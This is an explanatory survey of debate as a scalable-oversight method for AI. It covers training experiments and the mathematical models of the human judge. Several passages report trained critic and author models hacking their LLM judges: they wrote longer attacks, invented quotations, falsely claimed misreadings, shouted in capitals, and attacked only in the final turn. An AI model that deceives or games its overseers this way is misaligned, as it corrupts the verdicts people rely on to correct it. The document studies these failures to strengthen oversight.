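Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the perfect reward, a gain of only two percentage points. Kenton and colleagues consider it more important that accuracy levelled off. When the right answers are unknown, nobody can tell when accuracy has peaked, so training with a method that declines after its peak will often be stopped too early or too late.

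For debate, the researchers used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep two-player training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the author. Slower learning could delay hacking and the decline, but it would not by itself explain the higher peak. In preliminary runs, critics that did not learn alongside the author did about as well as no critic or worse, which also suggests that the trained opponent mattered.

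The researchers then told the author to give wrong answers. Training overrode the instruction, and the author's accuracy reached almost the same peak as before. Kenton and colleagues think solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer. In terms of the illustration above, this suggests a positive truth advantage on these problems. But this is a milder test than one using a model that has learned to deceive, because this model was following an instruction to mislead and abandoned it when misleading didn't help it win.

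Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was correct. Later it rarely did, even when its prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, because it received more reward when the judge rejected them. It learned to point out steps that the author had skipped, but also to quibble about the wording of the problem. In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues add that the critic used bold type and capital letters and insisted that the judge had to reject the solution.

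Another test suggests the reason is that the critic struggled to convince this judge, even though it could learn which solutions were wrong. When the researchers rewarded the critic for classifying solutions in line with the true verdicts, it learned to do so accurately. When they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the true verdict, it improved slowly.

To test a weaker judge, the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its reply to fewer than 50 words. The critic now relied mostly on bluffs. It invented quotations from the solution and falsely claimed that the author had misread the question. Letting the author answer these attacks made the verdicts more accurate, although the author also started writing in capitals and making accusations.

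The judge did better when both sides shouted than when only the critic shouted. This is the closest thing to a test of whether equal tricks cancel, but the extra turn also let the author correct false quotations, so the improvement may have come from the added information.

### When the critic hacks the judge

These results depended on limiting the length of the critic's speeches. In preliminary runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, apparently because the judge favoured length, and the author's accuracy collapsed. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but they also left the critic less room to explain a subtle mistake. Kenton and colleagues conclude that debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless the rules restrain them.

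In self-play, the same model plays both author and critic, so they are equally skilled, but the critic still has the advantage of going second. It can adapt its attack to the solution, while the author has to write a solution that will withstand an attack it hasn't seen.

In a similar experiment, Wells and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, both as an author of solutions to mathematics problems and as a critic of those solutions, with a weaker model as judge. The author's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. In an early run, the judge, the small model Llama 3.1 8B, rejected correct solutions increasingly often. Where the critic spoke twice, it learned to call the solution correct in its first speech and attack it in its last, when the author could no longer reply. The author's accuracy continued to improve despite this.

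It may seem odd that answers can get better while verdicts get worse. One explanation is that the author learns from the difference between two probabilities:

reward for being right = P(judge accepts | right) − P(judge accepts | wrong)

A harsh critic lowers both. With invented numbers, and assuming that 80% of the solutions are right:

| Critic | Judge accepts right solutions | Judge accepts wrong solutions | Reward for being right | Judge's accuracy |
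|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mild | 90% | 50% | 40 points | 82% |
| Harsh | 40% | 10% | 30 points | 50% |
| Always wins | 0% | 0% | 0 points | 20% |

The harsh critic cuts the judge's accuracy from 82% to 50%, yet the author keeps three-quarters of its reward for being right. Training compares the author's attempts with one another, so the part of the judge's error that affects right and wrong solutions alike cancels out. Once the critic always wins, right and wrong solutions get the same reward, which would explain the collapse in Kenton and colleagues' unrestricted runs. The same happens if an unopposed author learns to make the judge accept everything.

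Kenton and colleagues care little about the critic's honesty as long as the author's first answer improves. They expect to discard the critic after training, and they compare it to a defence attorney who argues a client's case regardless of guilt. Their approach works only if the critic's tricks do not depend on whether the solution is right. The two roles also share one model, so habits that training rewards in the critic could affect the author. Dividing the roles this way does not help in the original form of debate, where both debaters propose answers and training reinforces whichever wins.

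### Which errors a critic removes

Elasky and colleagues measured how a critic affects each kind of error, using untrained debaters on programming and logic problems. Judges who heard only one side accepted wrong answers more often than they rejected right ones, and hearing the model defend its answer made them more likely to agree with it, whether or not it was right. In training, a model could exploit this bias after learning only that the judge tends to agree.

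In three of the five pairings of debater and judge, adding a critic cut the share of wrong answers that the judge endorsed by 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points. The share of right answers that the judge rejected stayed about the same. By the formula above, this would increase the author's reward for being right by roughly 7 to 10 points.

In the other two pairings, the critic made no measurable difference. According to Elasky and colleagues, a critic helps only if it is better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checks its claims instead of taking its word. Neither condition held in these two pairings, where judges were much less likely to verify the answer themselves when they had a critic's opinion to rely on. The conditions are still a hypothesis because they rest on only five pairings. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal later added mathematics problems in *When does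 debate help a weak judge?* and reported that debate helped when the judge's ability was above a threshold.

It's unclear whether these benefits would survive training, because how a critic is rewarded may matter as much as how well it spots mistakes. Elasky and colleagues' critics could win by agreeing with an answer. Kenton and colleagues' critic started with similar instructions, but it was rewarded with whatever the answer's author lost, and it soon stopped agreeing. A trained critic might therefore still lead judges to accept fewer wrong answers, but also to reject more right ones, as in Wells and colleagues' early run.

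### Model judges and human ones

Every training result described here used language models as judges. Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained their debaters on the models' verdicts, as did Kenton and colleagues and Wells and colleagues. Elasky and colleagues used model judges without any training. No published experiment appears to have trained debaters on human verdicts and measured whether they learned to exploit people.

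These particular tricks may not work on human judges. Few people would mistake a comment in a solution for their own verdict, and a page of capital letters might make them more suspicious. Other errors might be worse in people, who get tired, remember little of a long exchange and bring their own false beliefs. Training would probably still find and use human judges' errors, because that requires only a judge whose errors recur and a learner that receives enough verdicts.

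Another difference, which could matter more, is that people can learn from the debates they judge. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge's parameters fixed, so a trick stayed equally effective no matter how often it was used. They suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will find its flaws, however intelligent that source is. A person may notice that one side always declares a catastrophic flaw and start to discount the claim. But they would need to see many debates from the same debaters and learn afterwards which verdicts were wrong. Liu and colleagues' participants each judged one debate, and in real debate training nobody could tell judges the right answer.

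In practice, debaters would mostly train against a learned judge, a model trained to imitate human judges. It can have systematic errors copied from people and others that come from imitating them imperfectly, and debaters could exploit either kind. The imitation errors are most likely to appear in the debates that training produces, which look least like the ones people judged.

Collecting new human verdicts on the debates that training produces would reduce the errors that come from the learned judge differing from people. It would not reduce the errors that people make themselves, because people judging the new debates would make the same mistakes again. To detect those, researchers would need people to judge debates with known answers from several stages of training. If people became less able to tell the honest side from the dishonest one as training went on, the debaters would be learning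 to exploit human errors.

Such a measurement is easy in mathematics, but the judge's task may also be easier there, because a judge can sometimes work out the answer and ignore both debaters. Kenton and colleagues warn that when a question has no objective answer, a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones. Nobody could calculate the MCC on such questions, so it would not reveal the hacking.

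## What mathematical models of debate assume about the judge

Since 2018, theorists have proved that under suitable rules an honest debater can beat a dishonest one, in some cases even when the dishonest debater has unlimited computing power. These proofs do not conflict with the training results above, because they assume a simplified judge. They cover a real judge's errors only if the simplified model includes those errors.

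### A machine that consults a person

In a 2025 post on systematic human errors, UK AISI describes the model behind much of this work. It has two parts. The *human oracle* H stands in for a person:

H: X → ΔY

X is the set of questions, Y is the set of answers, and ΔY is the set of probability distributions over answers. Given a question, H returns an answer drawn at random from that question's distribution. Computer scientists call H an oracle because a program can get an answer from it in one step but can't see how H produces it.

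The *verifier machine* M is the procedure a careful supervisor would follow with unlimited time. It usually breaks a hard question into a tree of smaller ones, gives H the questions at the ends of the branches, and combines the answers. M(H) is the result of running M on H's answers.

Running M in full would take far too many human answers, so debate serves as a shortcut in which the debaters argue about what M(H) would be and the judge checks only a small part of the tree. For debate to be safe in this model, two claims must hold. The first is that M(H) is safe, meaning that the careful procedure would give acceptable results with people as they are. The second is that debate leads to the same result as M(H). The theorems below assume the first claim and prove versions of the second.

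*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, an explanatory post on one of these models, also says that good supervision should give the AI the incentives it would have if human judgment were unlimited. Unlimited judgment would remove all the random error but none of the systematic error.

Suppose H is right 70% of the time on each of 300 questions. If M puts each question to 110 randomly drawn people and takes the majority answer, the chance of even one wrong majority is below 5%. (Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on such averages, bounds the chance of a wrong majority at e^−8.8 per question.) But if H is right only 30% of the time on one of the 300 questions, the majority will almost certainly get that question wrong, as in Condorcet's theorem. For M(H) to be safe, M has to reach its conclusion through other questions that H answers correctly, without knowing which those are. UK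 AISI calls this "a lot to ask of M" and proposes assuming instead that H's errors are limited in number, which the next section covers.

### Debate and polynomial space

Irving and colleagues gave the first theorem in their 2018 proposal. They replaced the judge with an algorithm that reads the question and the debate and outputs true or false. The algorithm must run in polynomial time, meaning the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. The debaters have unlimited computing power.

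Without any debate, such a judge can settle the problems in P, which a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one debater may offer evidence, the judge can settle the problems in NP, whose solutions are easy to check once found. Each further turn can add harder problems. If the number of turns may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE includes perfect play in Go with a limit on the number of moves.

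The theorem assumes that the judge makes no errors. For any problem in PSPACE, it guarantees only that some polynomial-time judge makes optimal play lead to the right answer, so the theorist can choose the judge to suit the problem. In practice, the judges are people, and nobody can choose an algorithm for them to follow. Irving and colleagues present the result only as an analogy.

One example is counting the primes up to a large number. The judge can easily test whether one number is prime, but there are too many numbers to test them all. Alice states the total and the counts for the lower and upper halves of the range. If her total is wrong, at least one of the half counts must be wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. Alice then splits that half, and they continue until a single number remains, which the judge tests. For a range of a million numbers, this takes about 20 splits.

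The procedure protects well against random error. A judge who errs at random on 1% of numbers has a 63% chance of making at least one error when testing every number up to 100, but a 1% chance in the debate, where the judge tests only one number.

### A wrong verdict that satisfies the theorem

A systematic error has a different effect. There are 25 primes up to 100. Suppose the judge classifies every number correctly except 91, which the judge takes for a prime although it is 7 × 13. A dishonest Alice claims that there are 26 primes, and Bob replies perfectly, always choosing the half where her count is false:

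| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 51–100 | 11 | 10 |
| 76–100 | 5 | 4 |
| 89–100 | 3 | 2 |
| 89–94 | 2 | 1 |
| 89–91 | 2 | 1 |
| 91 | 1 | 0 |

The judge tests 91, declares it prime, and Alice wins. Bob could not have won by challenging her other counts, because they are all true. If Alice had honestly said 25, a dishonest Bob could have led the judge to 91 and won.

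With this judge, optimal play gives 26, the number of integers up to 100 that the judge accepts as prime. This result still satisfies the theorem, because the judge's test is the only definition of a prime in the mathematics.

The judge would also have reached 26 by counting alone, so debate did not create this error. It reproduced M(H) exactly, including the mistake, so the remedy is to change M. If the rules let Bob name a factor, he could say 7, and the judge would only have to check that 7 × 13 is 91. The judge can do this correctly even while believing that 91 is prime.

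### A judge with limited patience

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, model a judge who reasons perfectly but hears only a few arguments. In their *feature debate*, the world is a list of features, each a number between 0 and 1, and the debate is about the value of some function f of those features. Both debaters know every feature, and each argument reveals one to the judge. The judge could check a feature and penalise a lie about it, so Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the analysis.

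The judge knows how likely each possible world is and has the patience for 2N features, N from each debater. After hearing them, the judge's estimate is

f̂ = E[f | the revealed features],

the average value of f over all worlds that fit what the debaters have shown. The debater whose answer is closer to f̂ wins.

If f depends on at most N features, optimal play leads to the truth, because either debater alone can reveal every feature that matters. In shorter debates, the error can be large. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of three switches are on, and each is on with probability one half. A judge who has seen two of the switches still considers both answers equally likely. The best answer for each debater is "50%", although the truth is either yes or no.

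The model therefore allows only one source of error, which is too little information. Kovařík and Carey do not analyse the human judge in detail, but they suggest including one as a parameter of the game's rules. With that parameter added, two kinds of mistake have different effects. A judge with wrong beliefs about which worlds are likely will still reach the right answer once the debaters have revealed every relevant feature, unless those beliefs rule out the truth. But a judge who misunderstands f, meaning how the features bear on the answer, will stay wrong however long the debate lasts.

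Real judges seem to fall short of this model even on the first kind. The model's judge would fully accept a checked fact, but in Carro and colleagues' experiment, more than half of the judges with a false general belief still chose the false statement after reading the honest debater's evidence.

### A judge who answers at random

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) extended the theory to include random error. It also limited the honest debater to little more computing power than solving the problem would take, but set no limit for the dishonest debater.

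In their example, a researcher asks for a review of studies on whether caffeine helps students learn, leaving out studies with clear methodological flaws. Whether a flaw is clear is a matter for human judgment, so it is a question for H. The debate runs as follows:

1. Alice carries out the review and writes down every step. Where a step depends on human judgment, she states the probability that a rater would say yes, for example 75% for "this study has a clear flaw".
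2. The debaters jointly generate a random number, which decides the outcome of the step according to that probability.
3. Bob can stop the debate at any step he thinks is wrong.
4. If he does, the verifier puts that one question to many raters. Alice wins if the share who say yes is close enough to 75%, and otherwise Bob wins.

The honest debater wins at least 60% of such debates against any opponent, and repeating the debate raises this as high as one likes. The number of human answers does not grow with the length of the review. It depends on a constant K, which measures how sensitive the review's conclusion is to changes in the raters' answers. For any other oracle H′,

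|P(M accepts, using H) − P(M accepts, using H′)| < K × (the largest gap between H and H′ on any question).

The number of human judgments required grows with K². Even for K = 1, the published formula requires about 20 million answers to the one disputed question, enough to measure the share of yes answers to within 1/600, so a constant number of judgments can still be large. Constants in proofs like this are often far larger than necessary, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues' computer-checked version of the proof uses different ones.

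The verifier compares Alice's 75% with the raters' answers, which may be wrong about whether the study is flawed. If 90% of raters wrongly call a sound study flawed, Alice has to predict 90% to be safe. If she predicts 0% because the study is sound, Bob can stop the debate there and win. The model represents what the debaters have learned about human judgment by giving them both direct access to H, so they know all of H's errors.

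The formula for K offers some protection against small biases. If K is 1 and a bias moves the raters' answers by at most 8.6 points on any question, the size of the shift in Liu and colleagues' experiment, then the probability that M accepts a claim changes by less than 8.6 points. A true claim that M would accept at least 67% of the time with unbiased raters would still be accepted more than 58% of the time. But if a false belief reverses nearly all the answers to one question, the largest gap is close to 1, and the formula gives no useful limit on how much the probability can change.

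In a second version of the protocol, Alice also proposes the plan or argument that M then checks. A claim counts as true if *there exists* an argument that M, using H's answers, would accept. If H has systematic errors, some of these arguments succeed only because of the errors, and Bob can't refute them because every step agrees with H. This amounts to judge hacking, but under the theorem's definition, the verdict is still correct. Rare random errors don't cause the same problem, because M must accept the argument with probability above two thirds.

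Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that human judgment is fallible but leave open what happens when H is wrong on some set of questions. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) studies similar proofs with a single AI in place of two debaters, and those proofs also treat the oracle's answers as given.

### When the honest debater can't find the flaw

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out her entire argument in steps that a person could judge. For hard questions, the argument could be impossibly long. Recursive debate avoids this by having her state a few subclaims and expand only the one Bob disputes.

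This creates a new problem, the *obfuscated argument*. A dishonest debater makes an argument that must contain a flaw but hides the flaw so well that neither debater can find it. Barnes encountered such arguments in 2020 while running debates between people.

The standard example is a large number x that is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows that x is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Alice claims that x is prime. To support this, she divides the numbers between 1 and x into ten ranges and claims, for each range, that it contains no factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false but not which. If he picks a range without a factor, Alice's claim about it holds up and he loses. If he happens to pick one with a factor, she divides it again.

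The judge in this example is faultless. If Bob could name a factor, one division would prove Alice wrong and the judge would accept it. With a biased judge, Bob finds the flaw and points to it, as he did with 91, but the judge sees nothing wrong. Giving the honest debater more computing power could help against an obfuscated argument, but not against a judge's false belief. An experimenter could tell the two failures apart by telling the honest debater where the flaw is and seeing whether the judge's verdict changes.

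*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) changes the rules so that Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, states the subclaims, and Bob, the estimator, assigns each one a probability. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. This continues down the tree until a human answer settles the last question.

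Suppose one of Alice's ten subclaims is false and nobody knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true and adds that exactly one is false, so her main claim must be false. To benefit, Alice has to find a probability that is far off. If she doesn't understand her own argument and picks a subclaim at random, it is true nine times out of ten, so Bob's 90% is nearly right and she gains little.

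The new rules make it harder for an honest Alice to win, because Bob can express a little doubt about every subclaim and let the doubts add up. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require *stability*. Take the true answers to the subclaims, and let each one change with a probability of at most δ, in any combination. An argument is stable with factor s if its conclusion then changes with a probability of at most s × δ. (The paper's symbol for this factor is ρ, which has nothing to do with the correlation between judges' errors.)

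For example, suppose 400 of 600 studies find that a drug works, and the conclusion follows the majority. About 100 of the 400 would have to be wrong to overturn it. If a random 100 are wrong, each of the 400 has a 25% chance of being wrong and the conclusion is certain to change, so s is 4. A mathematical proof with 600 necessary steps has s = 600, because the conclusion fails if any one step does.

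If Alice can answer all the subclaims correctly and her argument is stable, she will answer nearly all questions correctly once training reaches an equilibrium in which she commits to a strategy and Bob finds the best reply to it. If the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol can reject true claims, but Bob can still win against false ones. Bob's computation grows very quickly with the number of subclaims at each step. Ten subclaims multiply it by about a billion, so Alice must keep the number small. An earlier version of the paper defined stability differently, and its main theorem was wrong. The July 2026 version corrects the error.

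Stability can also protect against errors by the judge. In the drug example, the majority still stands if raters misjudge 50 of the 400 favourable studies in the same way. But the definition limits the effect of small doubts, not of definite mistakes. An argument whose conclusion repeats one subclaim is very stable, with s = 1, yet a single wrong answer from the judge about that subclaim overturns the conclusion.

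The rewards also depend most heavily on the human answer. They grow by a factor of s at each level down the tree, so that an honest Alice can always win back what she lost earlier. With s = 4 and five levels, the last reward can be 4,096 times as large as the first. Where H is wrong, an estimator who gives a true probability would lose heavily and would do better to predict H's error. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave systematic human error to future work.

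### How little the judge has to read

In *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026), Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues asked how many bits a judge has to read to decide a debate correctly. They call the smallest sufficient number the problem's *debate query complexity*.

Alice writes down the result of every elementary operation in a computation, and Bob gives the position of one result he disputes. The judge reads the position, then the disputed result and the two values it was computed from. With m operations, the judge reads log₂ m + 3 bits, which is 23 bits for a million operations and 43 for a trillion.

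The main theorem covers judges who may read a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length. The problems these judges can settle are exactly those in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with a limited amount of fixed advice for each input length. For an input of a million bits, the paper estimates that the judge reads around 20 bits, which is roughly the minimum if the answer depends on every input bit. The actual number depends on how many operations it takes to check the debate.

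This judge makes no errors. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also analyse a randomised judge, but only its choice of which bits to read is random. They list questions about human values as an open problem.

Most of the 23 bits only specify where the judge should look. The verdict depends on a single check, which hardly anyone would get wrong if it is a logical operation, but which people can consistently get wrong if it is a question of fact or value. Reading less gives a judge fewer chances for random errors, but it also removes other evidence that might have outweighed a systematic error.

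### What the abstraction is good for

Treating the judge as a black box let theorists study obfuscated arguments without waiting for psychologists to explain human error. Prover-estimator debate would be useful even if people never made mistakes. Researchers can also work on judges' biases without first solving obfuscation.

The theorems also give researchers specific conditions to examine when assessing whether people are good enough judges. People must answer the questions at the ends of the tree correctly more often than not. Small changes in their answers must not change the conclusion much. Arguments on the subjects that matter must be stable. Researchers could test the first condition on questions whose right answers they know.

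*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* compares the goal to cryptography, where engineers rely on protocols proved to work under clear assumptions. The comparison also suggests that a proof about debate is no help if the judge's answers are wrong, just as a proof that nobody can break a cipher is no help if an employee gives away the password.

A more serious objection is that the model treats H as fixed, whereas the design of the debate affects how people judge. The design determines which questions judges see, how the questions are worded, and what judges hear before answering. One can treat all of this as part of the question, so that a version with jargon and a plain version become different questions with different answers. The mathematics still works, but the set of questions then includes everything a debater could write, and no one could test people on all of it. UK AISI recognises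 that H and the design of the debate are connected, and wants assumptions about H that are plausible, testable and useful in proofs.

### Models that represent the judge's bias

Signal detection theory uses two numbers to describe *how* a judge is biased, which none of the theorems above does. Engineers and psychologists developed it in the 1950s for tasks such as spotting a faint signal on a radar screen. *Sensitivity*, written d′, measures how well an observer can tell a signal from its absence. *Response bias*, written c, measures how much evidence the observer needs before saying that a signal is present.

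Applied to the caffeine review, the signal is a flaw in a study. Let h be the share of flawed studies that raters call flawed, and f the share of sound studies that they call flawed. If the evidence that raters perceive follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of study, then

d′ = z(h) − z(f)

c = −[z(h) + z(f)] / 2,

where z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve (50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1). If d′ is zero, the raters can't tell the two kinds apart. If c is negative, they say "flawed" too readily.

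Suppose that raters call 98% of flawed studies flawed, but also 90% of sound studies that openly list their limitations. Then their sensitivity (d′) is 0.77 and their bias (c) is −1.67. A majority vote would reject nearly all of those sound studies, and this result would be acceptable under every theorem above. But the raters' answers still contain information about real flaws, so a supervisor who knew both rates could choose to exclude a study only when more than 95% of several hundred independent raters called it flawed. This rule would almost always be right.

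With a model of the bias, pooled verdicts can thus correct an error that most judges share, which a majority vote can't do. The debate protocol could stay the same, because the new rule belongs to M. But it would need more human answers, because a threshold this sharp makes the conclusion more sensitive to small changes in H, which raises K.

The same two numbers help to interpret Carro and colleagues' results for small models that judged debates in both orders. Here the signal is that the first speaker is right:

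| Judge | Chose first speaker when first was right | Chose first speaker when second was right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 83% | 58% | 0.75 | −0.58 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 68% | 73% | −0.15 | −0.54 |

Both models favour the first speaker about equally, but only Llama's d′ is above zero, so only its verdicts are worth correcting.

Signal detection theory also shows which errors can reverse the reward in training. In the formula from the section on training, an author's reward for being right is positive whenever d′ is above zero, whatever the value of c. Random errors bring d′ closer to zero, and a general leaning changes c. Both usually weaken the reward, but neither makes it negative. A shared false belief can, because it can push d′ below zero on the questions it affects. Carro and colleagues' small group of judges with the false belief were 44% accurate after a debate. This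 corresponds to a d′ of about −0.3 if they had no other leaning, though the true value could well be positive.

To use such a model, researchers would have to estimate d′ and c separately for each kind of question, using cases where they know the answer. The rule for the caffeine review fails if the 90% and 98% figures do not hold for the studies that debaters choose to dispute. A theorem about this judge would need a lower bound on d′ for every kind of question to which debaters can steer the argument.

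## Protocols designed to tolerate a limited share of errors

The theorems about debate assume that the careful procedure M gives safe results with people as they are. Irving (2025), in *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, looks for a weaker assumption. He starts with a procedure N that would be safe if people made no errors, or perhaps only random ones, but is unsafe in practice because they make too many errors. If the errors are rare enough, changing N or the debate rules might compensate for them, even though nobody knows which answers are wrong. He leaves it to other methods to handle errors whose locations are known.

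### The ε-fraction assumption

Irving's assumption limits how often the human oracle H is wrong:

Pr[H is wrong on x] ≤ ε, for a question x drawn from μ.

Here μ is a probability distribution over questions, and ε is a number between 0 and 1. H can give different answers to the same question, and Irving doesn't define when it counts as wrong. A natural reading is that H is wrong on a question when its most common answer is wrong, since asking more people can correct the other errors. On that reading, the assumption covers only systematic errors.

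If μ covers 10,000 equally likely questions and ε is 1%, people can be wrong on any 100 of them. The mistakes might be unrelated, or they might all depend on one false belief. There are more than 10²⁴¹ ways to choose the 100 questions, and the protocol has to be safe for all of them.

### Bob's right to reject answers

In Irving's protocol, Alice tries to convince the judge that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute it. Bob gets an extra power:

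1. He chooses a classifier R, which labels every possible question 1 (reject) or 0 (keep).
2. R may reject at most a share ε of questions, as measured by μ, so Pr[R(x) = 1] ≤ ε.
3. Whenever the protocol asks H a question that R rejects, Bob may replace the answer with any other.

Bob can use this power to reject exactly the questions that H gets wrong, because the assumption guarantees that they fit within his allowance. If he replaces those answers with the right ones, N runs on correct answers, and Alice can't win by relying on a human error. Bob has to know where the errors are for this to work, but the supervisors don't.

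Bob can also replace right answers with wrong ones. Irving concludes that if both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that is robust to an ε-fraction of errors. Alice loses if her statement is true but has no such argument, so her defeat doesn't show that the statement is false.

The earlier judge's only error on the numbers up to 100 is to call 91 prime. If μ gives each number the same weight and ε is 1%, Bob can change one answer. When Alice falsely claims that there are 26 primes, Bob corrects the answer for 91 and wins. When she truthfully claims 25, he doesn't correct it, the judge counts 26, and she loses. But if she claims between 20 and 30 primes, she wins, because changing one answer can only move the judge's count to 25 or 27.

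### Chains and redundant arguments

Suppose Alice wants to show that a drug works, and μ covers 1,000 equally likely questions, so Bob can rewrite ten answers.

| Alice's argument | Rewrites Bob needs | Survives ten rewrites? |
|---|---|---|
| One chain of 20 steps, all necessary | 1 | No |
| Three separate chains of 5 steps, any one sufficient | 3 | No |
| Eleven separate chains of 5 steps, any one sufficient | 11 | Yes |
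| A majority of 60 trials, of which raters accept 45 | 15 | Yes |
| The same 60 trials, if all rely on one disputed measure of recovery | 1 | No |

A long chain fails even if every step is sound, because Bob needs to reverse only one answer. The argument from 60 trials survives because he would have to reverse 15. In the last row, the trials share a premise, so Bob attacks that premise even though the argument looks redundant.

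Honest arguments need more redundancy than the table indicates, because they must withstand both the raters' errors and Bob's rewrites. Even if 50 of the 60 trials are favourable, raters might wrongly reject ten and Bob might reject another ten, leaving 30, which is not a majority. Alice therefore needs 51 favourable trials to be sure of winning. With perfect raters and no rejection rule, she would need only 31.

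Some redundancy is easy to add. *How to Avoid Debate* suggests rephrasing a question or asking several people and taking the majority answer. As with juries, asking more people removes only random error. Rephrasing helps with mistakes caused by particular words, but someone with a false belief about aircraft will probably get every version of the question wrong. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 post about using AI agents for safety research, warns that protocols such as debate have no good way to combine correlated evidence. If Alice presents many lines of support, the judge may not be able to tell how many are independent.

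### Which questions count

Bob's allowance has no definite size until someone chooses μ. Irving considers two candidates, the natural distribution and the induced one. He warns that a low error rate on the first may be weak evidence of a low rate on the second, since debaters might concentrate on questions that people rarely face.

Suppose people ordinarily face 100,000 equally common questions and get 1,000 of them wrong. The assumption then holds for the natural distribution with ε = 1%, even if trained debaters steer 90% of their debates to one of those 1,000 questions.

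If the rule measures Bob's allowance against the induced distribution, 1% covers hardly any of these errors, and Alice can win with false claims. If it uses the natural distribution, Bob can reject all 1,000 bad questions, so false claims lose. But he can instead reject a different 1,000, which may include everything an honest Alice needs. He can also reject any question people never ordinarily face without using any of his allowance, because its probability under the natural distribution is zero. The natural distribution therefore keeps the protocol safe in theory but may make it useless for unfamiliar questions, which need debate most.

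Irving points out that researchers can always find the induced distribution by observing trained debaters, while they may not know the natural one. However, the induced distribution depends on the rejection rule and changes as the debaters train, so an error rate measured at one stage of training might not hold at the next.

### Questioning an earlier copy of a debater

The classifier R has to label every possible question, so Bob can't write it down. Irving's solution borrows from cross-examination, a technique Barnes and colleagues introduced in their 2020 write-up.

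Dishonest debaters exploited ambiguous words. In one physics puzzle, an iceberg with a large air bubble inside floats in a tub of water. A dishonest debater argued that when the air escapes, the iceberg sinks lower and its displacement increases, so water spills out of the tub. The displacement increases only if "the iceberg" means the ice alone, but water spills only if the total displacement of ice and air increases. The dishonest debater could defend either step by switching to the meaning that made that step true.

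With cross-examination, the honest debater can ask a copy of the opponent, from the moment it made the argument, which meaning it intended. The copy doesn't know which step the honest debater will attack. If it always gives the same answer, the honest debater attacks the step that this answer makes false. If its answers vary, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction. Barnes and colleagues let debaters ask the same question roughly ten times and choose which answer to show.

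In the mathematical model, cross-examination extends debate from PSPACE to NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions a computer can check in exponential time. Human debaters cannot be copied as the model requires, so Barnes and colleagues proposed substitutes. In one, the debaters replay the debate when an answer seems to have changed to suit the situation. In another, each debater has a partner outside the room who answers the same question without hearing the later exchange. Barnes and colleagues had not tested the version with partners.

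### Cliff

Irving uses a saved copy of Bob, called Cliff, as the classifier:

1. The debate starts with a question, and the system saves a copy of Bob's state.
2. To find out whether R rejects a question, the system asks Cliff, then restores him to the saved state so that he remembers nothing.
3. The system draws sample questions from μ and checks that Cliff doesn't reject too many.
4. Alice and Bob debate. Whenever Cliff would reject a question that comes up, Bob decides the answer.

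Because the system resets Cliff each time, his answer can't depend on earlier questions. If the system words test questions and debate questions alike, he also can't reject at a lower rate during the test than he does later. The test needs no human answers. About 3,000 sample questions are enough to distinguish a 1% rejection rate from a 2% rate, with less than a 5% chance of error either way. For an ε of one in a million, the same test would take about 30 million questions.

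The main difficulty, which Irving acknowledges, is that Cliff must know before the debate starts which of all the possible questions are worth rejecting. Irving suggests building Cliff in stages as the debate moves down the tree of claims, but doesn't know how, because different branches can depend on the same question. If each branch had its own share of the allowance, a question might be rejected in one branch and kept in another, and H would then have two different answers to it.

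Real debaters also have limited computing power. Irving notes that Bob could then reject only sets of questions that he can describe efficiently, and Irving isn't sure how much of the guarantee would still hold. Bob should be able to describe errors with a simple pattern, which are also the ones debaters most easily learn to exploit. Scattered errors would be harder for him to describe, and a dishonest Alice could still use one if she happened to find it.

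### Setting ε without knowing the answers

In the comments on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for his work in cryptography, asked how anyone could set ε. Irving wanted assumptions about people that experiments can verify, but for many important questions, nobody has correct answers to check human answers against.

Irving replied that researchers can sometimes get more accurate answers by using more resources, such as teams of experts with more time. If they also know μ, which he says is hard, they can estimate ε by comparing ordinary answers with the better ones. If such a team checked the ordinary answers to 300 questions drawn from μ and found no errors, this would be good evidence (at the usual 95% level) that the error rate is below 1%. But the comparison detects only errors that the experts don't share, so it would miss a moral blind spot common to everyone.

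The human experiments described earlier can't fill this gap because they measured verdicts on whole debates, which were wrong between 16% and 48% of the time, rather than answers to the small questions on which a recursive debate ends. Those questions should be easier, but nobody seems to have measured how often people answer them incorrectly when debaters have chosen them.

Irving's other suggestion was that developers raise ε until the system starts to make less progress on some useful task, such as safety research, and then lower it slightly. He admitted that this option "isn't amazing". It finds the largest ε that still allows useful arguments, but safety requires an ε at least as large as the true error rate. If people are wrong on 2% of questions and useful work stops at an ε of 0.5%, no value of ε is both safe and useful, and this procedure would not reveal the problem.

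### Spending the whole allowance on one debate

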